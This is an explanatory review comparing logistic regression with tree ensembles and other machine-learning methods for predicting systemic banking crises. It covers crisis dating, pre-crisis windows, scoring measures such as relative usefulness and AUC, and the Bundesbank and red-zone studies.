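# Deep learning and econometric early warning systems for financial crises: reliability and interpretability compared

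## What a crisis early warning model does and how it is scored

An early warning model turns economic indicators, such as the growth of bank lending or the level of house prices, into a probability that a financial crisis will begin within a stated period. Most of these models predict systemic banking crises, in which bank runs, large losses and public rescues or forced mergers occur across a country's banking sector. Central banks use the models to monitor the financial system and to help decide when to apply macroprudential policy, meaning rules aimed at the banking system as a whole, such as requiring banks to build up extra capital while credit is booming. Taxpayers may have to pay for a rescue if a model misses a crisis, and banks and their borrowers bear the cost of needless restrictions if it gives a false alarm.

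The first generation of models, which concentrated on currency and banking crises, dates from the late 1990s, according to the review *Are Crises Predictable* (Wang and Zong, 2020). The global financial crisis of 2007–08 set off a second wave of work. In both periods, researchers mostly used small regressions. They tried neural networks on currency crises as early as 1999, but they have argued strongly only since the late 2010s that tree ensembles (averages of many decision trees) and deep networks (neural networks with several layers, or with memory across time steps) should replace the regression. Judging that argument requires knowing what goes into the models, what counts as a correct warning and how researchers compute a score, because each of these choices can change which model performs best.

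### The data and the crisis lists

An early warning model is built from a table with one row for each country in each period and one column for each indicator. No single country has had enough crises to fit a model, so researchers pool data from many countries. The Bundesbank discussion paper *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises* (Beutel, List and von Schweinitz, 2018) pools quarterly data for 15 advanced economies from 1970 to 2016. Its ten indicators cover credit relative to GDP, house prices, share prices, GDP, inflation, investment, the short-term interest rate, the current account, the exchange rate and the oil price.

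Seven of the ten variables enter as gaps (deviations from a trend), because the level of a ratio that drifts upward for forty years is not very informative on its own. Beutel and colleagues computed the trend at each date from past data only, except in the opening years of each country's series, where the filter needs a minimum stretch of data. If they had fitted the trend to the whole series, the measured size of the 2006 boom would have depended on the collapse of 2009, which no forecaster in 2006 could have known about.

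Adding an indicator can shorten the period a dataset covers. Earlier work had found the debt service ratio (the share of income that goes on interest and repayments) useful, and Beutel and colleagues wanted to include it. They left it out because the series starts in 1980 at the earliest, and including it would have removed about 400 of their 1,801 observations and five of the 13 crises before 2007.

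The other ingredient is a list of dates on which crises began. Three lists recur throughout this literature.

The Jordà-Schularick-Taylor macrohistory database covers 17 advanced economies from 1870. In the European Central Bank working paper *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction*, Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues (2021) count 90 crisis observations among the database's 2,499 country-years up to 2016, or about one in 28. The database merges several older chronologies, and experts on the individual countries confirmed the dates. It is attractive because it covers such a long period, but it gives a bank panic in 1890 the same label as one in 2008, and its indicators are only annual.

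The European System of Central Banks (ESCB) and the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, maintain a list of financial crises in European countries. *A new database for financial crises in European countries*, by Lo Duca, Koban and colleagues, introduced the list to give modellers precise start and end dates. The compilers first use a financial stress index to find turbulent periods in each country's history and add episodes from older databases. They then check each candidate against qualitative criteria, with judgement from national and European authorities. The current version is the ESRB's *European financial crises database* (2023).

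The third list, which Luc Laeven and Fabian Valencia have built up in successive editions at the International Monetary Fund, reaches well beyond rich countries. *Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026) records 164 banking crises between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases.

### From crisis dates to a pre-crisis window

To teach a model what the run-up to a crisis looks like, researchers use each crisis's start date to label the periods before it. The target is a pre-crisis window, in which a warning counts as correct, rather than the exact quarter. Researchers use a window because the event that sets off a crisis is often a shock that nobody could forecast, whereas the weaknesses that make the shock so damaging tend to build up over years.

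Beutel and colleagues predict crises 5 to 12 quarters ahead, as is common in work with quarterly data. The 5-quarter minimum gives a policymaker at least a year for a measure to take effect, and the 12-quarter maximum keeps the window close enough to the crisis for the indicators to show signs of it.

Suppose a crisis starts in the third quarter of 2008. The eight quarters from Q3 2005 to Q2 2007 get the label 1. The next four, up to Q2 2008, drop out of the data because a warning then would come too late to help, but the period was not calm either. The crisis quarters also drop out. Any quarter with no crisis under way and none in the following 12 gets the label 0. This leaves Beutel and colleagues with 171 pre-crisis observations and 1,608 calm ones. The 171 come from only 22 crises, which matters a great deal for models with thousands of adjustable parameters.

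Researchers drop crisis periods from the data because credit shrinks, house prices fall and output is weak during a crisis and for some time afterwards. If those quarters were labelled 0 along with the healthy ones, the model would have to learn to distinguish booms from a mixture of normal and depressed periods. Economists call the resulting distortion post-crisis bias. Bluwstein and colleagues, who use annual data and a window of one and two years before a crisis, remove the crisis year and the four years after it, along with 1933–39 and both world wars. Beutel and colleagues remove only the crisis periods because, they argue, the end dates in the European list already allow for the recovery. The Open Risk Manual's *European Financial Crises Database* entry lists separate fields for the end of crisis management and for the return to normal, so a researcher who uses that list still has to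 choose between them.

Beutel and colleagues also exclude crises that originated entirely abroad, because a model fed mostly with a country's own indicators has little chance of predicting them. The choice is defensible, but it makes the task easier than the one a central bank faces. Most of the 13 episodes that Laeven and Valencia added in their latest edition followed shocks from outside the financial sector, such as the fall in oil prices that began in late 2014 and hit Angola, Chad and Azerbaijan.

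### Why the dates are in dispute

The start date of a crisis depends on how a crisis is defined, because it cannot be observed directly. Laeven and Valencia require significant distress in the banking system and significant intervention by the authorities in response. Distress alone suffices when it is severe enough, for instance when bad loans exceed 20 percent of all loans, when banks holding at least 20 percent of the system's assets close, or when the cost to the state of restructuring the banks exceeds 5 percent of GDP. Otherwise, the authorities must have used at least three of six measures, such as deposit freezes, large nationalisations or liquidity support worth at least 5 percent of deposits and foreign liabilities. Laeven and Valencia acknowledge that they set these numbers by judgement.

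Credit Suisse shows how the rule for defining a crisis can change a model's score. The bank held 14.2 percent of Swiss banking assets when it failed in March 2023, and the central bank lent it about 168 billion Swiss francs. Laeven and Valencia do not count the episode as a systemic crisis, because that support came to 4.5 percent of the banking system's liabilities, below their 5 percent threshold, and the state spent nothing on restructuring. Passing the threshold would not have been enough by itself, since liquidity support is only one of the three measures required. A model that flagged Switzerland in every quarter of 2020 and 2021 would get eight false alarms under this rule, but eight correct warnings under a rule that counted Credit Suisse as a crisis.

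Disagreement about when a crisis began causes as much trouble as disagreement about whether to include it. Suppose two lists agree that a country had a crisis, but one dates its start to Q3 2007 and the other to Q3 2008. The warning windows then run from Q3 2004 to Q2 2006 and from Q3 2005 to Q2 2007, so only four of the eight quarters in each window overlap. A warning in early 2005 is correct under the earlier date but a false alarm under the later one.

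Baron and Dieckelmann (2019), in *Historical Banking Crises*, argue that existing crisis chronologies have real limitations, and offer a new database for 47 countries since 1870 that records causes, bank failures, panics and policy responses separately. Laeven and Valencia are less critical. They accept that different methods give different dates, but say the lists agree on a good deal, including much of what researchers conclude from them. Beutel and colleagues tested how their model comparison changed when they varied the weight on missed crises, the treatment of trends, the length of the sample and the crisis list. Replacing the European list with an older edition of Laeven and Valencia's changed the results most. Some methods did better and others worse, although the best regression kept its lead on most measures. Any ranking of models therefore depends on the list of dates used, and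 a narrow win on one list is weak evidence that a model is better.

### Two econometric tools

The simplest early warning system, the signals approach, uses no regression. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart developed it in *Leading indicators of currency crises*. The analyst watches several indicators separately, and when one crosses its threshold, it signals that a currency crisis may follow within 24 months. A lower threshold catches more crises but produces more false signals, so the analyst sets it to balance missed crises against false signals.

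In *The Twin Crises*, Reinhart and Kaminsky (1999) extended this work to banking crises and their links with currency crises. They found that banking problems typically came before a currency crisis, which then made the banking crisis worse, and that crises tended to occur as an economy entered a recession after a long boom. This pattern of boom followed by recession still guides the choice of indicators.

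The signals approach warns of a crisis when an indicator such as credit growth passes a threshold that it also passed before earlier crises, which is easy to explain to a minister. It is also crude, because an indicator just over its threshold counts the same as one far beyond it, and the basic version has no rule for weighing high credit growth against a healthy current account. Edison tested an extended version in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work*, a Federal Reserve paper, and found that it anticipated some of the crises of 1997–98 fairly well but had several weaknesses.

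Logistic regression, or logit, deals with both problems by putting all the indicators into one weighted sum and converting the sum into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

Here x₁ to xₖ are the indicators for one country at one date, and the β coefficients are weights that the computer chooses to make the observed labels as likely as possible. The formula converts the sum z, which can be any number, into a probability between 0 and 1. A very negative z gives a probability near zero, and a z of zero gives one half.

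Beutel and colleagues estimated the formula's coefficients on their full sample, with every indicator scaled so that 0 is its average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The constant β₀ is −2.771, so a country with average indicators has a 5.9 percent probability of being in a pre-crisis window. The credit gap has a coefficient of 0.531, so a gap one standard deviation above average raises the probability to 9.6 percent. If house prices, with a coefficient of 0.425, are also one standard deviation above average, the probability reaches 14 percent. It reaches about 80 percent if credit, house prices and investment are two standard deviations above average and the current account is two below.

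In a logit model, the effect of one indicator depends on the level of the others. Extra credit adds 3.7 percentage points to the predicted crisis probability when house prices are average and 5.3 points when they are high, because the logistic curve is steeper there. But the shape of the curve fixes that interaction in advance. A plain logit cannot represent an indicator that is harmless up to some level and dangerous beyond it, unless the researcher adds a term by hand. Bluwstein and colleagues report this pattern for global credit growth, which in their models has almost no effect on crisis risk at low and medium levels and a strong effect at high levels. Decision trees and neural networks can find such patterns without a hand-built term, but they can also find patterns that exist only by chance in the sample.

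### Turning probabilities into scores

A model issues a warning when its estimated probability of a crisis passes a threshold, which is usually low because crises are rare. Beutel and colleagues obtained a threshold of 10.9 percent for their full-sample logit, so the country at 14 percent above would trigger a warning even though the odds are about six to one against its being in a pre-crisis window. A fair test sets the threshold on the data used to fit the model, because a forecaster cannot know in advance which threshold will work best on future data.

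Each observation then falls into one of four groups: pre-crisis and flagged, pre-crisis and missed, calm and flagged, or calm and not flagged. The hit rate is the share of pre-crisis observations that the model flags. The false alarm rate is the share of calm observations that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

To choose between models, or between thresholds, one has to decide how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Relative usefulness, a measure that Lucia Alessi and Carsten Detken proposed in 2011, builds that decision into the score through a number µ between 0 and 1:

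L = µ × (share of pre-crisis observations missed) + (1 − µ) × (false alarm rate)

U = 1 − L / min(µ, 1 − µ)

L is the user's loss. The term min(µ, 1 − µ) is the loss from the better of two policies that need no model. Never warning misses every crisis and gives a loss of µ, and always warning makes every calm period a false alarm and gives a loss of 1 − µ. U is the share of that smaller loss the model removes. A perfect model scores 1, and one that only matches the better policy scores 0. Scores can also be negative, as they were on new data for all five methods when Beutel and colleagues gave their models only macroeconomic indicators such as GDP and inflation.

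In a hypothetical test set with 100 pre-crisis and 900 calm observations, Model A flags 80 of the pre-crisis observations and raises 180 false alarms. Model B flags 60 and raises 45.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80/100 = 0.80 | 60/100 = 0.60 |
| False alarm rate | 180/900 = 0.20 | 45/900 = 0.05 |
| Correct warnings among all warnings | 80 of 260 (31%) | 60 of 105 (57%) |
| Usefulness at µ = 0.5 | 1 − 0.200/0.5 = 0.60 | 1 − 0.225/0.5 = 0.55 |
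| Usefulness at µ = 0.6 | 1 − 0.200/0.4 = 0.50 | 1 − 0.260/0.4 = 0.35 |

Model A has a slightly smaller loss than model B at µ = 0.5, and a much smaller one at µ = 0.6, which represents a user more concerned about missed crises. For a user more concerned about false alarms, model B has the smaller loss whenever µ is below about 0.43. A claim that one model is more useful than another therefore needs to include the value of µ.

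The formula weighs the share of each class that is misclassified, not the number of errors. In the example, a missed observation is 1/100 of its class and a false alarm is 1/900 of its own, so at µ = 0.5 one miss adds as much to the loss as nine false alarms. Setting µ = 0.5 therefore already expresses a strong preference for catching crises, though it is easily read as neutral. Usefulness scores at different values of µ are not comparable. Model A makes the same errors and has the same loss of 0.20 in both rows, yet its usefulness drops from 0.60 to 0.50 because the alternative of always warning now has a lower loss.

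The signals literature uses its own measure, the noise-to-signal ratio, which is the false alarm rate divided by the hit rate. Model B does far better on this measure, at 0.08 against 0.25. But the ratio strongly favors models that rarely issue warnings. A model that gave one correct warning in a century and no false alarms would have a perfect score of zero.

The area under the curve (AUC) scores a model without requiring a choice of µ. The analyst lowers the threshold from its highest value to its lowest, plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate at each step, and measures the area under the resulting curve. This area is the chance that a randomly chosen pre-crisis observation gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen calm one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Models A and B might be one model at two thresholds. Straight lines from the bottom-left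 corner of the plot through their two points to the top-right corner have an area of 0.84 beneath them. The weakness of the AUC is that it includes performance at thresholds no central bank would use, such as one that flags most calm periods.

The Brier score measures how accurate the predicted probabilities themselves are. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is coded 1 for pre-crisis and 0 for calm, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.3 adds 0.49 to the sum before averaging if the observation turns out to be pre-crisis, and 0.09 if it turns out to be calm. The score depends heavily on how common crises are in the test data, so it can be used to rank models on the same sample but not across samples.

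In a test on the years after mid-2005, the best logit model of Beutel and colleagues flagged 45 of 60 pre-crisis observations and 35 of 241 calm ones. Its missed share was 0.25 and its false alarm rate 0.145, which gives a usefulness of 0.605 at µ = 0.5. The AUC was 0.852 and the Brier score 0.125. When they fitted and scored the same model on the full sample, the AUC was lower, at 0.810, while the Brier score looked much better, at 0.073. The two measures rank these results differently largely because pre-crisis observations make up a fifth of the test period and under a tenth of the full sample.

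A usefulness of 0.605 should be judged against the best achievable score, since no model can be expected to reach the maximum of 1. Beutel and colleagues consider a case where half of all observations have an 80 percent probability of crisis and the other half 20 percent. A forecaster who knew these probabilities exactly, and warned whenever they exceeded one half, would still miss a fifth of the pre-crisis observations and raise false alarms in a fifth of the calm ones, for a usefulness of 0.60. The best possible score depends on how often crises fail to happen even when the conditions for them are in place. A score near 1 is therefore suspicious, since the model may have memorised its data.

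### The dispute

Careful researchers using these measures have reached opposite conclusions about whether machine learning models outperform the logit. Bluwstein and colleagues set two models to catch 80 percent of crises and found a false alarm rate of 31 percent for the logit and 18 percent for an ensemble of extremely randomised trees. Beutel and colleagues found that random forests and similar methods fitted past data almost perfectly but performed worse than the logit on later data. Advocates of flexible models argue that crises arise from thresholds and combinations of indicators that a weighted sum cannot express, and that networks that read indicators as a sequence should do better still. Sceptics answer that a few dozen crises are too few to estimate so many parameters reliably, that some of the reported gains come from tests that use later data to make earlier predictions, and that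 a central bank cannot act on a warning it cannot explain. Even if the gains are real, it is unclear whether a lower false alarm rate or a few more quarters of lead time, the interval between a usable warning and the start of the crisis, would change what policymakers do.

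## The case for econometric models

Economists who defend the logit point out that crises are rare. Beutel and colleagues had 22 crises to work with, so a logit with ten indicators and an intercept would have only two crises for each parameter. The logit's defenders see its rigid form as an advantage with so little data, because it leaves little room for fitting chance patterns. They also argue that the run-up to a banking crisis has looked much the same for decades, with credit, asset prices and foreign borrowing all rising, so a model fitted on old crises can warn of new ones. And they value coefficients that an official can read, check against economic reasoning and defend in public.

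### The Bundesbank comparison

The most detailed evidence comes from the test by Beutel and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Financial Stability* in 2019, which compared the logit with four machine learning methods. A decision tree splits the observations with a series of yes-or-no questions about single indicators, such as whether the credit gap is above some value, and takes the share of pre-crisis observations in each final group as the probability. Their random forest averages 1,000 such trees, each grown on a random part of the data. The nearest-neighbours method finds the past observations most similar to the current one and counts how many preceded a crisis. A support vector machine finds the boundary, which can be curved, that best separates pre-crisis from calm observations.

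All five methods used the same observations. Each was run on four sets of indicators: credit and asset prices, the domestic economy, external conditions, and all ten indicators together.

Machine learning methods have settings that the researcher must fix in advance, such as the number of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour model. Beutel and colleagues chose these by cross-validation, in which a model trains on part of the data and is scored on the rest, using only data from before the third quarter of 2005. They held out 12 consecutive quarters for every country at once, so that a model scored on Sweden in one quarter of 1989 had not been trained on Denmark in the same quarter. They did not use cross-validation for the final scoring, because research on predicting civil wars had found that using it both to choose settings and to score models exaggerates how well machine learning performs.

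The final test used recursive forecasting, refitting every model for each quarter from Q3 2005 onwards on what a forecaster would have known at that date and then predicting that quarter. This restricted the labels as well as the indicators. In early 2006, for example, nobody could yet say whether early 2004 was a pre-crisis period, because the 12-quarter window was still open. The training data for a forecast made in Q1 2006 therefore stopped at Q1 2003, except for later quarters whose label a crisis had already settled. As a result, the models had to give almost all their warnings of the 2007–08 crisis after training on only the 13 earlier crises.

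With all ten indicators, the results at µ = 0.5 were as follows.

| Method | Usefulness in sample | Usefulness out of sample | Pre-crisis quarters flagged (of 60) | Calm quarters flagged (of 241) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.511 | 0.605 | 45 | 35 |
| Decision tree | 0.674 | 0.126 | 18 | 42 |
| Random forest | 0.990 | −0.003 | 10 | 41 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.955 | −0.062 | 4 | 31 |
| Support vector machine | 0.930 | −0.186 | 9 | 81 |

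On the data used to fit it, the forest flagged all 171 pre-crisis observations and raised only 16 false alarms. On new data it flagged about one in six of both the pre-crisis and the calm quarters, so its warnings were uninformative. A better threshold would not have fixed this, because its AUC was 0.521, barely above chance. The logit scored higher on new data than on old, probably because many countries went through large credit and housing booms at the same time, which made the test period easier than average.

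The forest did much better with fewer indicators. Using only credit, house prices and share prices, it had an AUC of 0.730, against 0.737 for the logit. Beutel and colleagues write that every machine learning method was significantly worse than the logit with these indicators by all three of their measures, but they do not mark the forest's AUC or Brier score as significantly worse in their results. Adding the other seven indicators raised the logit's usefulness from 0.368 to 0.605 and lowered the forest's from 0.246 to about zero.

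Overfitting would explain this pattern. Credit and house prices move slowly, so a quarter in the middle of a boom looks much like the quarters on either side of it, and a flexible method can score well by recognising the episode. Extra indicators make each episode easier to recognise. A forest is meant to reduce overfitting by averaging trees that make different mistakes, but Beutel and colleagues suspect that trees grown on the same few booms make similar ones. Their tuning results are consistent with this, since the cross-validated setting for the ten-indicator forest makes nine of the ten indicators available at each split, which leaves the trees little room to differ.

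### Why a near-perfect fit is a warning sign

Beutel and colleagues give an example with crisis probabilities of 80 and 20 percent, in which even a forecaster who knew these probabilities would score only 0.60. This is a theoretical reason to suspect the forest's score of 0.990. They support it with a simulation by Boissay, Collard and Smets, who built a theoretical economy in which credit booms cause banking crises. Even a forecaster who knew the true probabilities in that economy would miss about a third of the crises, and a logit fitted to the simulated data did almost as well as that forecaster.

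If a logit already gets near the best achievable score, a method that fits the past much more closely must be fitting events that were down to chance, and it will do worse on new data. However, nobody knows the best achievable score for real crises, and the logit's 0.605 is close to the example's 0.60 only by coincidence. Crises in the simulated economy also come from a single mechanism, which may suit a logit better than history does. A weaker argument avoids these assumptions. A usefulness close to 1 can only be genuine if crises are almost certain in advance, which few economists believe.

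### Changing the setup

Beutel and colleagues then changed one part of the setup at a time. The table gives usefulness on new data. Its last column shows the best score among all 16 combinations of machine learning method and indicator set, chosen after the results were known.

| Setup | Logit, all ten indicators | Random forest, all ten indicators | Best machine learning model, any indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
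| Main test | 0.605 | −0.003 | 0.390 |
| More weight on missed crises (µ = 0.6) | 0.514 | −0.420 | 0.286 |
| Growth rates in place of gaps | 0.485 | −0.046 | 0.293 |
| Data from 1980 only | 0.505 | −0.041 | 0.239 |
| Laeven and Valencia's crisis list | 0.527 | 0.062 | 0.305 |

The logit leads by roughly 0.2 or more in every row, but it loses some narrower comparisons. With growth rates and only the credit and asset price indicators, for example, nearest neighbours scored 0.293 and the logit 0.242. In the fourth row, dropping the 1970s removed about a sixth of the observations and lowered the logit's score by 0.1, even though financial markets were more tightly controlled in that decade and its data might have misled a model of later crises. Beutel and colleagues conclude that a longer sample helped more than a more uniform one.

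They also fitted the logit only on data from Q3 2005 onwards and used it to "predict" everything earlier. Its usefulness fell to 0.273, which is still positive but far below the main result, and its AUC fell to 0.681.

### Coefficients an official can defend

The five statistically significant indicators in the logit all have the sign economists would expect. Averaged over the sample, a one-standard-deviation rise in the credit gap adds 3.8 percentage points to the probability of being in a pre-crisis window. The figure is 3.6 points for investment, 3.0 for house prices and 1.4 for share prices. A one-standard-deviation improvement in the current account lowers the probability by 4.5 points. These effects are large relative to the average probability of about 9.5 percent. The coefficients on the other five indicators, including inflation and the oil price, are not statistically significant.

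Because the logit is a weighted sum, an official can break a warning into parts. Take a country with a credit gap two standard deviations above average, house prices one above, a current account one below, and everything else at its average. With the published coefficients, the sum is:

z = −2.771 + (0.531 × 2) + (0.425 × 1) + (−0.630 × −1) = −0.654

This gives a probability of 34 percent, well above the warning threshold of 10.9 percent. Credit accounts for half of the rise in z above its average level, the current account for 30 percent and house prices for 20 percent. The official can also calculate that if credit returned to normal, the probability would fall to 15 percent, still above the threshold, so tighter lending rules alone would not end the warning. Credit and house prices tend to rise together, which makes either coefficient harder to interpret alone, but anyone with a calculator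 can check the arithmetic.

Officials will also want coefficients that change little from year to year. When Beutel and colleagues refitted the model each quarter from 2005 to 2016, the credit coefficient had a standard deviation of only 0.033 around a full-sample value of 0.531. For investment, the figures were 0.018 and 0.499. The coefficients on the current account and house prices moved more, with standard deviations of 0.077 and 0.073. This is a weaker test of stability than it seems, because data from before mid-2005 make up more than four-fifths of the sample and every refit includes most of them. Still, the estimates stayed close to their old values as the largest financial crisis in decades entered the data.

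The logit can also show how uncertain its predictions are. Beutel and colleagues refitted it on 1,000 resampled versions of the training data to get a range for each predicted probability. They suggest acting when the whole range is above the threshold, not acting when it is all below, and investigating further otherwise. In the main test, the range was entirely above or below the threshold for 139 of the 301 observations. Among these, the model flagged 33 of 39 pre-crisis quarters and only 5 of 100 calm ones. The other 162 observations, including 21 of the 60 pre-crisis quarters, would have needed further investigation.

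### Writing the nonlinearity by hand

Researchers who know which combination of indicators is dangerous can add it to a logit themselves, as the model's defenders point out when critics say it misses such combinations. Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) did this in *Predictable Financial Crises*, using annual data for 42 countries from 1950 to 2016.

They first looked at credit growth alone and found that it predicts crises only weakly. A one-standard-deviation increase in the three-year growth of private debt relative to GDP raises the chance of a crisis within three years by 5.3 percentage points. They then sorted the country-years into five bands of credit growth and three bands of asset price growth, and counted how often a crisis followed in each of the 15 cells. The danger was concentrated in one corner of the grid, which they call the red zone:

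Red zone = 1 if credit growth is in the top fifth and asset price growth is in the top third; otherwise 0

A country can enter a red zone for businesses, based on business debt and share prices, or for households, based on household debt and house prices. It enters the business red zone when, over three years, business debt has risen by more than about 9 percentage points of GDP and real share prices have risen by more than about 30 percent. A crisis followed within three years in 45 percent of country-years in the business red zone and 37 percent of those in the household red zone, compared with about 7 percent in normal times, when neither credit nor asset prices are growing fast.

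The regressions separate the effect of high credit growth and high asset price growth occurring together from the effect of each alone. For businesses, high credit growth alone adds 11.5 percentage points to the three-year crisis probability, and high share price growth alone adds 7.4, which is not statistically significant. When both occur, the probability rises by a further 19.4 points. For households, fast-rising house prices alone add nothing, but the combination adds 20.9 points on top of the 9.1 from credit growth. Greenwood and colleagues used a linear regression and report that a logit gives very similar effects.

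The red zone is in effect a decision tree with two questions, written by people rather than chosen by an algorithm. The questions come from an old idea, associated with the economists Hyman Minsky and Charles Kindleberger, that booms financed by debt tend to end in crises. Greenwood says in Harvard Magazine's *Predicting Financial Crises* (2021) that "you don't have to do any fancy analysis to uncover" the pattern. Because the idea is old, the researchers are less likely to have found the rule by searching the data.

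Greenwood and colleagues took their red-zone cut-offs from the whole sample, including years after the crises they were trying to predict, which could make the red zones look more predictive than they were. When they recomputed the cut-offs each year from past data only, the extra crisis probability in the red zone fell from 38 to 34 percentage points for businesses and from 30 to 24 for households. When they ended the sample in 2000, the business result hardly changed and the household result became stronger, so the pattern was detectable before 2007. The household red zone had no predictive value in developing countries, but the sample contained only 106 observations for them.

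The simple rule also misses many crises and gives many false alarms. At least one of the two red zones preceded 32 of the 50 crises, leaving 18 without a warning, and 109 of the 170 country-years with a warning had no crisis within three years. Looser cut-offs caught 41 crises, but only 20 percent of the country-years they flagged led to a crisis. Across all possible cut-offs, the AUC was between 0.74 and 0.77, measured on the same data used to develop the rule. The ten-indicator logit had a higher AUC, 0.81, on its own data, but the countries, years and crisis lists differ too much for an exact comparison.

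Another hand-written term helps with crises that come from abroad, which Beutel and colleagues left out of their test. Greenwood and colleagues added the share of countries in the red zone each year, which raised the share of variation the regression explains at a three-year horizon from 11 to 19 percent. In 2007 Germany was far from the red zone, but about a third of the sample countries were in it. The regression gave Germany a 37 percent chance of a crisis within three years, and one began in 2008.

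Other researchers have tried to improve the logit by adding new kinds of information. In *Early warning models for systemic banking crises*, Huynh and Uebelmesser (2022) fitted two logits to annual data for 32 advanced economies from 1975 to 2017. One used only economic and financial indicators, and the other added election timing, the government's political leaning and its leader's time in office. The political indicators gave a small but statistically significant improvement on several measures. Crises were less likely under left-wing governments and under leaders who had been in office longer.

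Huynh and Uebelmesser chose a logit partly because they wanted to interpret the political coefficients, which would have been harder with a black-box model. Their forecasting evidence is weaker than that of Beutel and colleagues because their main specification removes trends with a filter that uses future data. Only a robustness check uses a filter limited to past data. It is also unclear how useful a coefficient on left-wing government is to a central bank, which cannot act on it.

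### Objections and replies

The most serious objection for readers interested in deep learning is that Beutel and colleagues left neural networks out of their reported comparison. They experimented with them, but each network has to be fitted many times from different random starting points, and their tuning and resampling procedures would have multiplied that computation. They report that tentative results for networks with a single hidden layer did not suggest significant gains. They consider deep networks potentially interesting for future research but say that these may overfit too. That is a reasonable expectation given the random forest's results, but it is an extrapolation. Their study is direct evidence only about the four machine learning methods it tested, which do not include newer tree ensembles such as extremely randomised trees.

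A second objection is that the test comes close to measuring only which method would have predicted one global crisis. The crisis dates that Beutel and colleagues used put nine crises in the test period. Eight of these began between Q3 2007 and Q1 2009 and account for 52 of the 60 pre-crisis quarters. The ninth is Italy in 2011. The confidence ranges do not capture this problem, because they come from resampling only the training data. They show that the logit's lead does not depend on which past quarters it was trained on, but they cannot show that it would lead before a different kind of crisis. Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that 2007–08 dominates their test period. Their best reply is the set of alternative setups, but those all draw on the same crisis too.

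Hindsight may also have helped the logit through the choice of indicators, since researchers knew by 2018 that credit and house prices had boomed before 2008. Beutel and colleagues limited this problem by choosing their ten indicators in advance on economic grounds rather than searching for the best-performing set. Economists had also identified credit and asset price booms as warning signs before the crisis. Borio and Lowe, for instance, showed in 2002 that they had preceded banking crises in 34 countries. All five methods used the same indicators, so hindsight could have inflated every score. It would favour the logit only if knowing the right indicators in advance helps a simple model more than a flexible one. That is plausible, because flexible methods are supposed to be good at finding useful patterns among many candidates.

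Outsiders cannot easily settle these questions by rerunning the test, because although Beutel and colleagues have published their code, some of the data belong to the Bundesbank and cannot be shared. Other researchers have compared the methods using different samples and test designs, and some have found that machine learning performs better. Beutel and colleagues accept that a more sophisticated method might outperform the logit, and that machine learning may be the better choice on other, possibly larger, datasets.

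## The case for tree ensembles and other flexible classifiers

Greenwood and colleagues could specify the red zone in a regression by hand because economists had suspected for decades that booms in credit and asset prices lead to crises. Advocates of flexible classifiers believe that other thresholds and combinations of variables also matter, and that an algorithm can find them from even a few dozen crises. Their best evidence comes from methods that average hundreds of decision trees.

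### Thresholds and combinations

Bluwstein and colleagues found both kinds of pattern in their 17 countries. Risk rises steeply once credit growth passes about 3 percent a year, and this nonlinearity is strongest for global credit growth. In their best model, a straight line explains 40 percent of the variation in what global credit growth contributes to predicted risk, while a cubic curve explains 92 percent.

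The most important combination is fast domestic credit growth and a yield curve that is flatter than usual across the other countries. Most crises in the data followed this combination, and the interaction contributes more to the model's predictions than most single indicators do. The yield curve is the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, which is normally positive. When the gap shrinks or turns negative (an inverted curve), banks that borrow short and lend long earn thinner margins, and investors may take bigger risks to keep up their returns.

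The level of interest rates also matters. Bluwstein and colleagues added an interaction between the slope of the yield curve and the short-term rate to a logit, and it was statistically significant. By their coefficients, a one-standard-deviation flattening of the curve multiplies the odds of being in a pre-crisis window by about 3.0 when short rates are average, by 4.9 when they are one standard deviation below average, and by 1.9 when they are one standard deviation above.

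There are too few crises to add many such terms by hand. The 12 indicators make 66 possible pairs, but the dataset has only 49 usable crises. A logit with every pair would be too unstable to use, and picking a few after looking at the data is also a form of overfitting. A tree method searches the same pairs, so its value depends on how well it avoids fitting chance patterns.

### How a tree splits the data

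A decision tree begins with all the training observations in one group. The algorithm tries every indicator and every cut-off, divides the group in two each time, and measures how mixed the two halves are. A common measure is the Gini index:

G = 2p(1 − p)

Here p is the share of pre-crisis observations in a group. G is 0 when all the observations are of one kind and 0.5 when the group is evenly split.

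Suppose a group holds 100 country-years, 20 of them pre-crisis, so G is 0.32. A cut at 4 percent credit growth puts 30 country-years on the high side, 15 of them pre-crisis, and 70 on the low side, 5 of them pre-crisis. The two sides have G values of 0.50 and 0.13, which average 0.24 when weighted by size. If no other cut gives a lower average, the algorithm keeps this one and repeats the search within each side.

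Among the 30 high-credit observations, the best cut might be a yield curve slope of zero. Suppose 16 of them have an inverted curve, of which 13 are pre-crisis, and 14 have a normal curve, of which 2 are pre-crisis. If the tree stops there, its predicted probabilities are the pre-crisis shares in the final groups: 7 percent with low credit growth, 14 percent with high credit growth and a normal curve, and 81 percent with high credit growth and an inverted curve. The yield curve affects the prediction only when credit growth is high, and the modeler did not have to specify that in advance.

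But the 81 percent rests on 16 observations, which may come from only a few crises. And because each split depends on the ones above it, a small change in the data can rearrange the whole tree. This happened in *Identifying excessive credit growth and leverage*, Alessi and Detken's study of banking crises in the European Union. Their tree for the full sample splits first on the debt service ratio, at 18 percent, but their tree for data up to mid-2006 splits first on the deviation of the money supply from its trend.

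### Averaging away the errors

If different trees make different mistakes, averaging them cancels some of the error. Suppose each of B trees has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two trees have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average is:

ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/B

Adding trees shrinks only the second term, which almost vanishes with 1,000 trees. Averaging then removes about 40 percent of a single tree's variance if the correlation between trees is 0.6, and about 90 percent if it is 0.1. Designing a good ensemble is therefore largely a matter of lowering that correlation.

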